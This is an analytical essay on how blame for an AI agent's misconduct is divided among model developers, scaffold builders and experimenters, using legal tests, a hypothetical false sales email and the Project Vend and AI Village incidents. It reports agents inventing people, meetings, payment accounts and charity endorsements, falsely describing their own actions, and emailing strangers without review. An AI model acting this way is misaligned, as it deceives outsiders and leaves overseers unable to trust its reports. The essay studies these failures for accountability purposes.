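# Dividing blame for an AI agent's misconduct among model developers, scaffold builders and experimenters

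## The parties behind an agent and the kinds of responsibility

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as email or a web browser, that let it pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software and file expense claims. Researchers also run experiments to see what agents do with a real budget and inbox when nobody is watching every step. An experimental agent often combines one organisation's model with a second organisation's software and a third's goals. When it deceives or harms somebody who never agreed to take part, each organisation can blame the other two, often with some justification.

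Dividing the blame is hard partly because the facts are scattered, and partly because "who is responsible?" is really several questions with different answers.

### The parts of an agent and who controls them

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, describes an agent as a model running in a loop. The model plans, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan, then repeats until it finishes or stops to ask a person. The post lists four components: the model, a harness, tools and an environment. Its example is an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The model can read the receipts but needs a tool to submit them, and a rule in the harness might make it flag anything over $100.

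The word "harness" has no settled meaning. In that post it covers the instructions and guardrails, while in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), published a week earlier, it also includes the loop and the tools. The wider sense suits the division of blame better, because one party often writes all of that code. Another common name for it is "scaffold", meaning the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a loop to run in. A few settings still need separate entries, because different people often choose them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, lists goals and constraints as one component and the runtime safeguards that watch for anomalies and block forbidden actions as another.

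| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text and picks the next action | The model developer, or lab, which trains the model and offers access to it |
| Scaffold | Runs the loop, connects the tools, stores memory | The scaffold builder: a company, a contractor or an open-source project |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before it starts work | The experimenter, often from the scaffold builder's template |
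| Goal | States what the agent is to achieve | The experimenter, who decides to run the agent and lets it act on the world |
| Permissions | Fix which tools the agent may use and which actions need a person's approval | The scaffold builder decides which settings exist; the experimenter picks among them |
| Monitoring | Records what the agent does and stops it if necessary | Split: the lab can watch traffic to its model, the scaffold builder provides logs, and the experimenter reads them or doesn't |

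One more party stands outside the table: the outsider, a person or organisation whom the agent affects and who agreed to nothing.

The right-hand column gives only defaults. For example, an experimenter who downloads an open-source scaffold and rewrites its email tool becomes the scaffold builder for that tool. There can also be more parties than the table lists. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists seven steps from collecting training data to monitoring the finished system, and notes that a separate firm in a separate country may carry out each one.

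Most disputes arise because one party sets the goal and another builds the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. The user chooses the goal and the agent works out how to reach it. So if the agent lies, an experimenter can truthfully say that nobody told it to, and the lab that it didn't know about the goal.

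Knowledge is just as scattered among the parties. Reed and colleagues write that developers know their models' limitations and known ways of failing but don't know how people will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less expert, yet they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own use best but may know nothing about flaws in the model or its adaptation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, similarly argues that model providers cannot fully foresee risks that arise only with a particular architecture, set of tools and operating environment. It also accepts that some risks, such as the leaking of sensitive training data, are best handled once, in the model, rather than by every firm that builds on it. That seems right, and it means a lab can sometimes, but not always, be expected to have foreseen and fixed a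 fault. The lab's responsibility depends largely on whether the fault appears across many uses of the model or only in one set-up.

Statutes and contracts use other names for the same roles. Under the AI Act, a "deployer" is whoever uses a system, roughly the experimenter. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the intermediary who adapts the model, roughly the scaffold builder, and "recipient" for the outsider. Two people can therefore agree that "the deployer is responsible" and mean different companies.

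### Four arrangements

Sometimes a lab and a partner run the experiment together. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and the evaluation firm Andon Labs had a Claude model run an office shop. The lab is then both model developer and co-experimenter, so it cannot claim that it didn't know how the model was being used. Responsibility for joint decisions can be hard to assign. If both organisations helped write the system prompt and neither recorded who wrote which line, each may honestly believe that the other checked it.

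An outside group can also run labs' models as an ordinary customer, by opening an account, accepting the lab's usage policy (the rules on what customers may do with the model) and paying for what it uses. Commercial agents are often built this way. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* mentions Trellix, a cybersecurity firm that investigates security issues with Claude, and Block, a financial company whose agent gives non-technical staff access to its data. AI Village, a public experiment with agents built on several labs' models, is another example. The lab may not know that the experiment exists. It trains the model, sets the terms of use and can cut off access, while the group sets the goal and supervises the agents day to day. An experiment that uses several labs' models has several model developers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of autonomous agents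 and their failures, warns that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility becomes diffuse across owners, users and system designers.

When a lab hires a contractor to test its model, the two tend to split the experimenter's role. The lab decides that the test should happen, and the contractor may write the tasks, build the test environment and start the run. If the environment turns out to have a live internet connection, somebody has to find out who configured the connection and who had agreed to check it, because "the experimenter" could mean either the lab or the contractor.

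Finally, one organisation may fill every role, as when a lab's own staff test its own model in its own scaffold. The outsider then has only one organisation to contact, but that organisation must still divide the blame among its teams and managers. For the 2026 evaluations in which agents under test got into outsiders' real systems, an early task is to determine whether this arrangement or the contractor's applied.

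### Four questions about one harm

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses of "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", which they take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: A caused O; A had a role with duties attached; A is legally liable for O; A is morally responsible for O. The practical questions are slightly different when an agent has harmed an outsider. They are who helped cause the harm, who is to blame for it, who is liable, and who must answer to the outsider.

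Causal contribution comes first because it is the broadest kind of responsibility. Porter and colleagues use the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), under which a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. Many conditions can pass this test, and it does not rank them, so it is well suited to listing the parties involved but poorly suited to dividing responsibility among them. Dividing responsibility requires estimating how much each party's choice changed the chance or severity of the harm. Either way, identifying a party as a cause does not accuse it of wrongdoing. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that tells patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people so strongly associate it with blame.

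Blame is the moral judgement that a party did wrong and had no adequate excuse. Porter and colleagues hold that a party is to blame only if it was a cause of what happened, could have chosen otherwise (the control condition), could have foreseen the consequences (the knowledge condition), and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally expect. When nobody can tell which individuals inside a company made a decision, they suggest initially attributing it to the institution.

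Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. Its conditions vary with the branch of law. Negligence is the main route to liability in common-law countries when the parties have no contract. Porter and colleagues list four conditions for it: a duty of care owed to the claimant, a breach of that duty, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that the duty covers. Who is liable can differ greatly from who is to blame. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver carried criminal liability. She had been negligent, but so had others, judging by the well-documented engineering failures.

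Porter and colleagues treat causing a harm as a necessary condition of being liable or to blame for it. *What's my role?* (2024), which works from the same taxonomy, notes an exception for vicarious responsibility, which a party can bear without any causal contribution, as an employer can for an employee. The two views can be reconciled: someone must have caused the harm, but the law may hold someone else liable for it. An investigator who starts by ruling out every party that did not cause the harm may therefore rule out the party that has to pay.

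The remaining kind of responsibility is answerability, the duty to respond to the person harmed by explaining what happened, correcting any falsehood and dealing with the complaint instead of passing it along. Porter and colleagues treat responsibility *to* others as implicit in duties such as the duty of care. In experiments that affect outsiders, it should be treated separately because it arises before anyone has established fault. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a ship's captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on board whether or not he caused it. The experimenter is in much the same position because he or she decided to run the agent among people who had no say.

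The experimenter has a duty to answer for what a model wrote, even though it may be the party least able to explain why the model wrote it. That duty includes getting the explanation from others. If the experimenter cannot get one from the lab or the scaffold builder, its contracts have a gap that it should have noticed beforehand.

### A false email to a shopkeeper

Suppose a university group wants to know whether an agent can sell things. It rents access to an AI company's model, uses a scaffold that a small software company maintains, and sets the agent the goal of persuading local shops to stock a reusable coffee cup. The agent emails a shopkeeper that two neighbouring shops sold out of the cup within a week, though no shop has ever stocked it. The shopkeeper orders £400 worth from the manufacturer and sells almost none.

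The group had chosen a setting that required a person to approve every email. The software company had disabled that setting in an update, knew from its own tests that unapproved sales emails often contained made-up claims, and told nobody. The lab had published a warning that its model sometimes makes up facts.

All three contributed causally. If the model had not tended to make things up, if an approval step had been in place, or if no sales goal had been set, the other factors would not have been enough to produce the email. The shopkeeper's decision to trust the email also passes the NESS test, but nobody would blame him for it. The software company deserves most of the blame because it knew of the danger, could have removed it and kept quiet.

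Liability is less clear. Under English law, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a law firm's summary of a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, deceit requires that the developer or user intended the false output or was reckless about its truth, and also intended somebody to believe it. The group neither intended the false output nor was reckless about its truth. The email may well count as the group's own statement because it was sent on the group's behalf, but a negligence claim would also require carelessness, and the group had taken a sensible precaution. The software company was careless, but it is doubtful that it owed any duty to a shopkeeper it had never heard of. The Law Commission says it is currently unclear what duties each firm in an AI supply chain has. Quite possibly, nobody is liable and the shopkeeper bears the £400 loss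 himself.

The group is still accountable to him, because it chose his shop or let the agent choose it, and because it is the only party he can find.

If a research assistant at the university had noticed that the approvals had stopped and carried on anyway, the assistant would share the blame with the software company. The university might then have to pay as employer, even if nobody in its management did anything wrong. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), another summary of the same statement, confirms that employers can be vicariously liable for staff who use AI negligently. The model, the software update and the sales goal would still be causes.

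### Why the agent is not one of the parties

No court today can hold an agent responsible for an email it sent, because AI systems have no separate legal personality and so, as the Law Commission explains, cannot be sued or prosecuted. An agent also has no money to pay with. An experimenter may write an opening balance into the system prompt, but the money belongs to whoever holds the account. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce agrees that AI systems lack legal personality. SCL reports that the Taskforce also concludes that, since an AI system cannot owe duties, nobody can be vicariously liable for it in the way an employer is for a clerk. A claimant therefore has to find a person or company with a duty of its own.

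The moral case against treating the agent as a party is more open to argument. Many philosophers point to a lack of consciousness or understanding. Porter and colleagues instead argue that an AI system does not act voluntarily, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. A reader who doubts this may still share their practical worry that talk of transferring responsibility to a machine lets people shed their own. The Dutch tax authority tried something similar after its scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument on the grounds that an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output takes on the regulatory responsibility that goes with it.

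*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appears to take the opposite view. It places "ultimate responsibility" on the agent, including for cleaning up any mess that involves third parties, and holds the end user finally responsible for having used the whole chain of services. But by "agent" it means the coordinating wrapper, as a proxy for its author's intent. The people who would pay are therefore the scaffold builder and the experimenter, while the lab is treated as one supplier among several. This dismisses the lab too quickly, because a lab whose model readily invents sales figures has contributed a fault that no wrapper author introduced. *Agents of Chaos* includes the lab among the candidates for responsibility, along with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action, the deploying organisation and the framework developers who gave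 the agent unrestricted power to run commands on a computer. It concludes that current designs make responsibility neither clearly attributable nor enforceable.

Legislatures could give AI agents some form of legal personality. The Law Commission describes this option as "potentially radical" and doubts that current systems are advanced enough to warrant it. Legal personality would not help the shopkeeper much unless the agent also had assets or insurance.

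### The order of work

Whoever divides the blame should first reconstruct who decided what from the prompts, settings and logs, because every later judgement depends on that record. They should then test which of those decisions made a difference to the harm. Next come the usage policies and contracts, which set out what each party promised and who bears the cost if a promise is broken. These facts and promises help to establish what the outsider can claim and from whom. Moral blame comes after that because it depends on what each party knew, could control and had undertaken to do. For some harms, there may be no person who meets the usual conditions for moral blame. The 2026 evaluations that reached real people and systems are a hard test of this procedure, and they supply much of the material for the remaining task, which is to settle responsibilities before the next experiment begins.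 The university group can send the shopkeeper a correction on the day it discovers the email, without waiting for any of these steps.

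## Reconstructing who decided what

A decision register is a table of the human choices that shaped an agent's conduct. Each row holds one choice, with columns for who made it, what they knew at the time, what else they could have done and which record proves it. For the false email to the shopkeeper, the most important row would cover the software company's decision to disable the approval setting. The company could have left the setting on or warned its customers. Its release notes would prove the change, and its test results what it knew.

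The agent's own actions don't get rows, because its invention of sales at two neighbouring shops is the event that needs explaining. The rows are for the people who gave the agent a mailbox and a sales goal and supervised it too little. Omissions get rows if somebody could have acted. Each entry in the knowledge column needs a date, because everyone involved learns a great deal once there is a complaint.

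The companies under investigation hold much of the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the useful records into three groups: activity logs, which include system prompts, user prompts and the scaffold's own logs; system documentation, including change logs; and information about the tools. Developers and deployers may hold material that nobody else can see, such as the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it acts). The paper suggests that they include this material in an incident report or keep it for investigators who ask. Some of it is sensitive, so investigators will probably have to negotiate for it.

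### Hilbert's five layers

A register can easily end up listing only the last person who touched the agent, and working from a fixed list of places to look guards against this. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) divides the making and running of an AI system into five layers and argues that people make deliberate choices at every layer. Martin Hilbert is a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms. His argument is mainly about American law, but the layers work as headings for a register in any jurisdiction.

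The first layer is the objective, the quantity that training pushes the model to increase or reduce. For a language model, that might be accuracy in predicting the next word, or the ratings that human judges give its answers. This objective is different from the goal that an experimenter later gives the agent. The second layer, training and alignment, covers the choice of data, the design of the model and the refinement that shapes its habits. The lab is usually responsible for both layers. At deployment, a company, often a different one, decides what the model is for, who will encounter it, what the system prompt contains and which safeguards to include or leave out. The fourth layer is user instructions, the specific requests that people type. The last layer, care after deployment, covers watching for harm and acting on it.

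The scheme needs two adjustments to fit agent experiments. Hilbert has no separate layer for the scaffold, so the scaffold's tools, memory and permissions go under deployment. Each needs its own row, because a contractor may have built a component that the experimenter only switched on. The experimenter's goal belongs to deployment if it is in the system prompt and to user instructions if somebody types it as a message.

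In his table, Hilbert assigns care after deployment to users and operators, but elsewhere he extends it to companies. He draws an analogy with an American case in which parents had a continuing duty to supervise a child once they had notice of the child's harmful online conduct. The analogy suggests that the register should include a row for anyone who received a warning.

Nobody at a lab or a university chooses the exact words an agent writes, and each can offer this as an excuse. Hilbert replies that unpredictability "does not dissolve responsibility; it grades it", and uses dice to explain. The maker of a die that can only land on one face knows the result of every throw. The maker of an ordinary die doesn't, but did choose to give it six equal faces. If five identical throws in a row would cause damage, the maker can foresee that this will happen in about one in 1,300 sets of five throws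 (Hilbert's figure of 0.01% is nearer the chance of five throws of one particular number), and can redesign the die or warn people. After a clear warning, more of the responsibility passes to whoever keeps throwing. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of faces, whose odds the lab has shaped.

For Hilbert, liability depends on whether a party's deliberate choices made this *category* of output a foreseeable risk. Hilbert grades the seriousness of the fault by what the party knew or should have known, using American criminal law's scale of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

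Whether an agent's misconduct was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is categorized. Every lab knows that its models make mistakes, so the category "mistakes" makes everything foreseeable and everyone responsible, while "a thank-you email to this programmer on Christmas Day" is too narrow for anyone to foresee. A workable category suggests a specific precaution. "Agents with a mailbox and a target will write to strangers who don't want to hear from them" is about right, because having a person approve each message would largely prevent it, and earlier incidents can prove that somebody had already seen it happen.

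Hilbert's other premise is that each layer is the work of an identifiable person or company. This is probably true in principle, but it can still be difficult to name the right one.

### Project Vend

For about a month in 2025, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. The agent made a series of false claims, though no outsider seems to have been harmed. Two organisations shared the decisions behind the agent.

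On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons, to sign its original contract with the firm. The next morning it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. During the same month it told customers to send Venmo payments to an account it had made up. Of these errors, this one could most easily have cost somebody money, and Anthropic does not report whether it did.

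The system prompt is hard to attribute. Anthropic published part of it and introduced it as the one "that we used", but did not name the drafter. Andon Labs built the project's hardware and software and had already published Vending-Bench, a simulated version of the same business, so its staff may well have written the prompt, though this is a guess. Until someone produces the version history, the register should read "Anthropic and Andon Labs; drafter unknown".

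The prompt's wording matters as much as who wrote it. The prompt makes Claudius the owner of the business and gives it a name and a home office, which could encourage a model to play a human shopkeeper. But it also includes the line "You are a digital agent" and explains that humans at Andon Labs can do the physical work. Whoever wrote that line correctly told the model what it was, and the model later got this wrong.

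Andon Labs employees also restocked the shop, for which the prompt set an hourly fee. The company played the wholesaler too, but nobody told the agent this. The email tool Claudius used to contact its supposed wholesalers could not send real email, and some exchanges that its instructions described as email took place on Slack, an office chat service. Anthropic concedes that parts of the set-up were "somewhat deceptive" but does not blame them for the episode, and it admits that it doesn't know what triggered the confusion. The register should therefore record these choices without treating them as causes. The fake email tool was also a sensible precaution, since it meant the agent could not email a rival firm to carry out its threat to replace Andon Labs.

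| Layer and choice | Who made it | What they knew | What else they could have done | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: make Claude a helpful general assistant | Anthropic | Afterwards, it suspected that this made the agent too ready to grant discounts | Train a model specifically to run a business | Training and test records |
| Deployment: cast the agent as owner of the shop | Anthropic and Andon Labs; drafter unknown | That the agent would deal with real customers | Explicitly forbid claims to be human | Published part of the prompt; its version history |
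| Deployment: have Andon Labs pose as the wholesaler | Anthropic and Andon Labs | That the agent had a false picture of its set-up | Tell the agent | Anthropic's account; planning messages |
| User instructions: press the agent for discounts and free items | Anthropic employees | That they were talking to an AI | Shop normally | Slack history |
| Care: keep the agent running after "Sarah" | Anthropic and Andon Labs; no supervisor named | An Andon Labs employee had spotted the invention | Pause it overnight | Slack history; staff messages |

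Phase two, which Anthropic described in December 2025, needs its own register. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7. Claudius received new instructions, a customer database, a web browser and a tool for creating payment links, though it still had to go through a person to buy anything. Anthropic opened shops in New York and London. It also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the agent in their newsroom, which Anthropic did not control, so people outside both companies took over part of the care layer there. The organisers added no new guardrails against manipulation.

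They also made a second agent, Seymour Cash, the chief executive, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Seymour granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and, in Anthropic's view, had many of the same blind spots. A register should therefore record the human decision to let one copy of a model check another, since an entry reading "Approved by the CEO" would be useless.

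People caught several of the worst mistakes. One staff member stopped the two agents from agreeing a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 American law forbids. Another pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire a security officer, let alone at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A register for phase two should record whether either staff member had been asked to watch the agents, because relying on a helpful colleague to read the chat is a weak safeguard.

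### The AI Village email to Rob Pike

Sage, an American non-profit that also publishes as AI Digest, runs AI Village. The project gives models from several labs their own computers, internet access and a shared chat, and usually sets them a new goal every week or few weeks. On Christmas Day 2025, a Village agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Pike posted the email online with a furious, profane reply.

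The software developer Simon Willison reconstructed the events from the Village's public replay page, which loads what appear to be full transcripts of the agents' activity (Willison, 2025, *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*). He saved the data and had an AI coding tool extract every entry that concerned Pike. At 18:37:38 UTC the agent reported that it had found Pike's email address. It had added ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which reveals the email address of the change's author. By 18:39 it had typed the subject line, by 18:42 it had typed six paragraphs of thanks, and at 18:43:34 it reported the email as sent. Nobody reviewed the email before it was sent. Pike's copy bears the time 5:43 am, which is the same minute in a time zone eleven hours ahead of UTC.

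The email to Pike named the model and the project and included a notice that he was dealing with an AI system, so it did not deceive him about its origin. He objected to receiving it at all.

The agents' full instruction was more specific than "Do random acts of kindness", the goal Willison gives. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the message that "adam", evidently the Village's co-creator Adam Binksmith, posted on 22 December. He asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that it was appreciated. The message did not mention email, but it set no upper limit on the number of acts, and the confirmation rule more or less required the agents to be in touch with people. Mass emailing was therefore a fairly natural way to pursue the goal, which makes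 it hard to argue that the agents strayed from what they were asked to do.

But the agents ignored half of what Binksmith had asked for. According to an AI-written summary on the same page, they had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day and had received one confirmed positive response. Nearly all of those acts should have scored nothing under Sage's own rule. The agents had built an elaborate routine to check that each email was sent, and the Pike email passed it when the sent count rose from 58 to 59. So the register needs a row for the models' training as well as one for the goal.

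Sage had also made the emails possible. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each new agent gets a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail, and may install any software on its computer. Once a goal is under way, staff typically send one to four steering messages a week because they want to see how the agents behave on their own. Sage therefore also chose to intervene rarely, but its research didn't require letting the agents email strangers without review.

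For Sage, the most important column is the one showing what it knew. On 21 November, a month before the kindness goal, it had published Tekofsky's analysis of the agents' earlier emails. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most of them containing false claims. Several said that Heifer International had validated the agents' tool for checking eligibility for benefits, when the charity had turned it down. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

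The AI-written summary also describes Binksmith replying to one of the agents overnight on 22 December. If that is right, he had seen at least one of their messages before the email to Pike, though not necessarily one sent to a stranger. The transcripts and his mailbox could settle the matter.

Binksmith answered Willison's criticism on Twitter. He wrote that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage hadn't "really grappled with" the problem. He said Sage had now changed the prompt to forbid unsolicited emails, and probably should have done so when the agents started writing to organisations as part of a goal to reduce poverty. His admission settles two columns of the register, because it shows that Sage had an alternative and had reason to use it by November. He also thought that the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind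 Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* quotes another part of the reply, where Binksmith defends observing how agents pursue open-ended goals as "generally valuable and important". That is a fair reason for giving agents email accounts, but it doesn't explain why nobody approved what they sent.

Sage conceded more in its later review of the year, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, in which Tekofsky writes that the invented partnerships and the spam "could have been foreseen", although the severity and exact form of such failures are hard to predict. This is very close to Hilbert's distinction between a category of output and a particular output.

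On 26 December Binksmith forbade the agents to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and 37 minutes later he extended the ban to comments and code contributions on GitHub. Sage has since introduced a tool that agents must use to request approval before contacting a real person. Staff see the recipient and the text, and approve only messages that should provide substantial value to the recipient. This still relies on the agent's obedience. Willison notes that closing the Gmail accounts wouldn't have been enough either, because an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail elsewhere.

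| Layer and choice | Who made it | What they knew | What else they could have done | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: train Claude Opus 4.5 and offer access to it | Anthropic | No sign that it knew of this run | Make the model warier of writing to strangers | Training and customer records |
| Deployment: give each agent a mailbox and open internet access | Sage | About 300 attempted emails by November | Approve each message, as it later did | Binksmith; Tekofsky |
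| Deployment: set no rule against unsolicited email | Sage | The same | Add the rule before 22 December | Binksmith's reply in Willison; dated prompts |
| User instructions: ask for as many acts of kindness as possible | Binksmith, for Sage | That agents had sent false claims in bulk for earlier goals | Limit the goal to people who had asked for help | Kick-off message at AI Digest |
| Care: let the emails continue until 26 December | Sage | Unclear | Pause the run | Transcripts; staff messages |

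Anthropic had different roles in the two projects. In Project Vend it helped run the experiment, and its own staff were the agent's customers, so the open questions are about how it and Andon Labs split the work. In AI Village, as far as the record shows, it only supplied the model. Willison writes that Anthropic had nothing to do with running the experiment, and he criticises the decision to sign the emails "Claude Opus 4.5" because some angry readers assumed Anthropic had sent them.

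OpenAI also supplied the Village, and its GPT-5.2 sent a similar thank-you note to the Carpentries, an educational non-profit. The similar behavior of two labs' models is a reason to look closely at the goal and the mailboxes they shared, though measuring the effect of each choice is a separate task. An investigator should still ask Anthropic whether anyone had complained to it about the Village before Christmas, and what its usage policy required of Sage.

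### Common faults in a register

Missing logs are the most basic problem. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which collected records of agent runs from 21 sources, excluded 698 runs of one benchmark because their logs kept only the last phase, leaving 503 complete runs. An investigator with such a log cannot see how the run began. Even complete records can be hard to assemble. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes them as scattered across files, databases and monitoring systems. In a shared experiment, those may belong to three organisations with different rules about what to delete, so it is worth asking all of them on the first day to preserve everything.

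People change prompts without noting the date. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no clear boundary between Project Vend's phases because the organisers kept adjusting the set-up. Entering "phase one" in a register is therefore not precise enough, and the register must include the prompt in use on the day of the false claim.

Public accounts change too. Sage's November analysis described the agents as having "sent about 300 emails" when Willison quoted it, but the wording is now "attempted to send". It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes an older version of the Village summary, in which the agents "interpreted" the kindness goal as an instruction to email famous programmers. The current version reports only that they sent hundreds of emails. Both edits may be improvements, but "interpreted" attributes the choice to the agents, and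 investigators relying on different versions would write different registers, a problem that dated copies avoid.

The model behind an agent can also change during a run. Claudius ran on three models under the same name, so readers cannot tell which model a complaint about "Claudius" concerns unless the organisers logged the dates of the switches. Naming Village agents after their models helps, but Sage later ran a second Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold. An agent's saved memory can also affect its behaviour. One Village agent, Gemini 2.5, filled its notes with supposed software bugs and then treated its next misclick as another bug. Tekofsky points out that with only one copy of each model, Sage cannot tell the model's habits from the effects of its saved memory.

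An agent's own explanation of what it did can be false, even if it is tempting to accept. Claudius's notes described a meeting at which Anthropic's security team told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. An investigator with only the notes would have wrongly concluded that somebody had modified Claudius as an April Fool's joke.

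Agents can get smaller matters wrong in the same way. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of a day in the Village, describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 claiming to have mentioned a reader's question earlier, when it was Opus 4.5 that had mentioned it. The Village's memory system makes such errors last, because every 40 actions or so an agent writes down what to keep and starts afresh from those notes. It can then mistake something it made up for a fact. Tekofsky suspects that this happened to o3, an OpenAI model that made up placeholder data and then forgot that it was fake.

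The chain of thought is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, but it is not conclusive. Sage reviewed 109,000 summaries of its agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. It also found self-serving falsehoods with no such intention in the reasoning. An expressed intention to fabricate is therefore worth recording, but its absence doesn't establish an honest mistake.

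AI-written summaries need the same caution, and Sage attaches a warning to its own. The summary appears to be wrong in saying that the agent discovered complaints from two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, at 18:10 on 25 December. The agent's own list, which Willison recovered, shows that it emailed van Rossum at 18:28 UTC (10:28 am Pacific time). The summary also quotes an agent's comment that the complaints vindicated "Adam's new policy", which dates from 26 December. The agent probably found the complaints that day, after it had emailed Pike. The earlier time would alter the register, because it would mean that the agent wrote to Pike half an hour after learning that recipients objected, and that Sage had a last chance to step in.

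## Testing which contribution made the difference

A full decision register can list a dozen choices, and some of them will have made no difference to the harm. The usual way to find these is the but-for test, which means checking whether the harm would have happened anyway if the party had chosen differently. In an English case from the 1960s, a hospital doctor refused to see a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The refusal was careless, but the man would have died even with prompt treatment, so the court held that it had not caused his death.

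In the case of the shopkeeper and the reusable cups, the model's tendency to invent facts, the disabled approval setting and the sales goal all pass the test, so the test gives no way to rank these three causes.

The but-for test can also clear everyone. Suppose two agents had each emailed the shopkeeper the same false sales figures, and either email would have persuaded him. Without one email, he would still have ordered the cups because of the other, so neither was a but-for cause of his loss. The NESS test avoids this mistake by counting both as causes, but it doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

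In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose measuring a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before the party's own choice decided the outcome. Their example is a vote among 11 people. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of her six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If she wins 11–0, five other people would have had to switch before one voter's choice became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. For each of the two emails to the shopkeeper, k is 1 and the degree is 1/2.

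These degrees add up to 6 in the close vote and to 11/6 in the unanimous one, so they are not shares of a whole. The measure works well when fixed rules connect choices to outcomes, for example when an investigator wants to know which of several reviewers let an email through. It works less well for the agent itself, because the same model with the same scaffold and goal may lie in one run and not in the next. An investigator can rarely find out what would have happened in a particular run, but can find out how often the agent lies across many runs.

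### The swap test

In a swap test, the investigator reruns the task many times with the original parts, then many times with only one part replaced (the model, the scaffold or the goal), and compares how often the misconduct occurs. The investigator should define the misconduct in writing beforehand, and the people who classify the transcripts should not know which set-up produced them.

A handful of reruns is not enough to measure the rate of misconduct accurately. With a true rate of p and n independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 30% and 100 runs, this is about 4.6 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be between 21% and 39%. Even if 100 runs produce no misconduct, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

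The result also depends on the replacement, or baseline. An agent can't run without a model or a goal, so "removing" the model means using a different one. A lab would prefer a replacement that lies as often as its own model, while an experimenter who wants to blame the lab would prefer the most honest model on the market. A fair replacement is one that a careful party in the same position could have used at the time, which rules out a model the lab released a year later.

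A rerun never exactly reproduces the original run, because websites change and so do the people who answer the agent's emails. It would also be unethical to rerun the AI Village's kindness goal by sending strangers more unwanted emails. The investigator would have to simulate the recipients, and a capable model may notice the simulation. Anthropic and OpenAI models in the Village both sent thank-you notes, which is roughly equivalent to a model swap. But it is a weak test, because the agents shared a chat and may have copied one another.

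### A worked example with three factors

Suppose an investigator suspects three factors: a risky model, a scaffold that lets the agent send emails without approval, and a high-pressure sales goal. Each has a safer alternative, which makes eight possible set-ups, and the investigator runs each one 100 times. The baseline is the set-up with all three safer alternatives. All figures are invented.

| Factors present | Cases of misconduct above baseline, per 100 runs |
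|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Risky model | 4 |
| Loose scaffold | 2 |
| Pushy goal | 4 |
| Model and scaffold | 10 |
| Model and goal | 18 |
| Scaffold and goal | 8 |
| All three | 38 |

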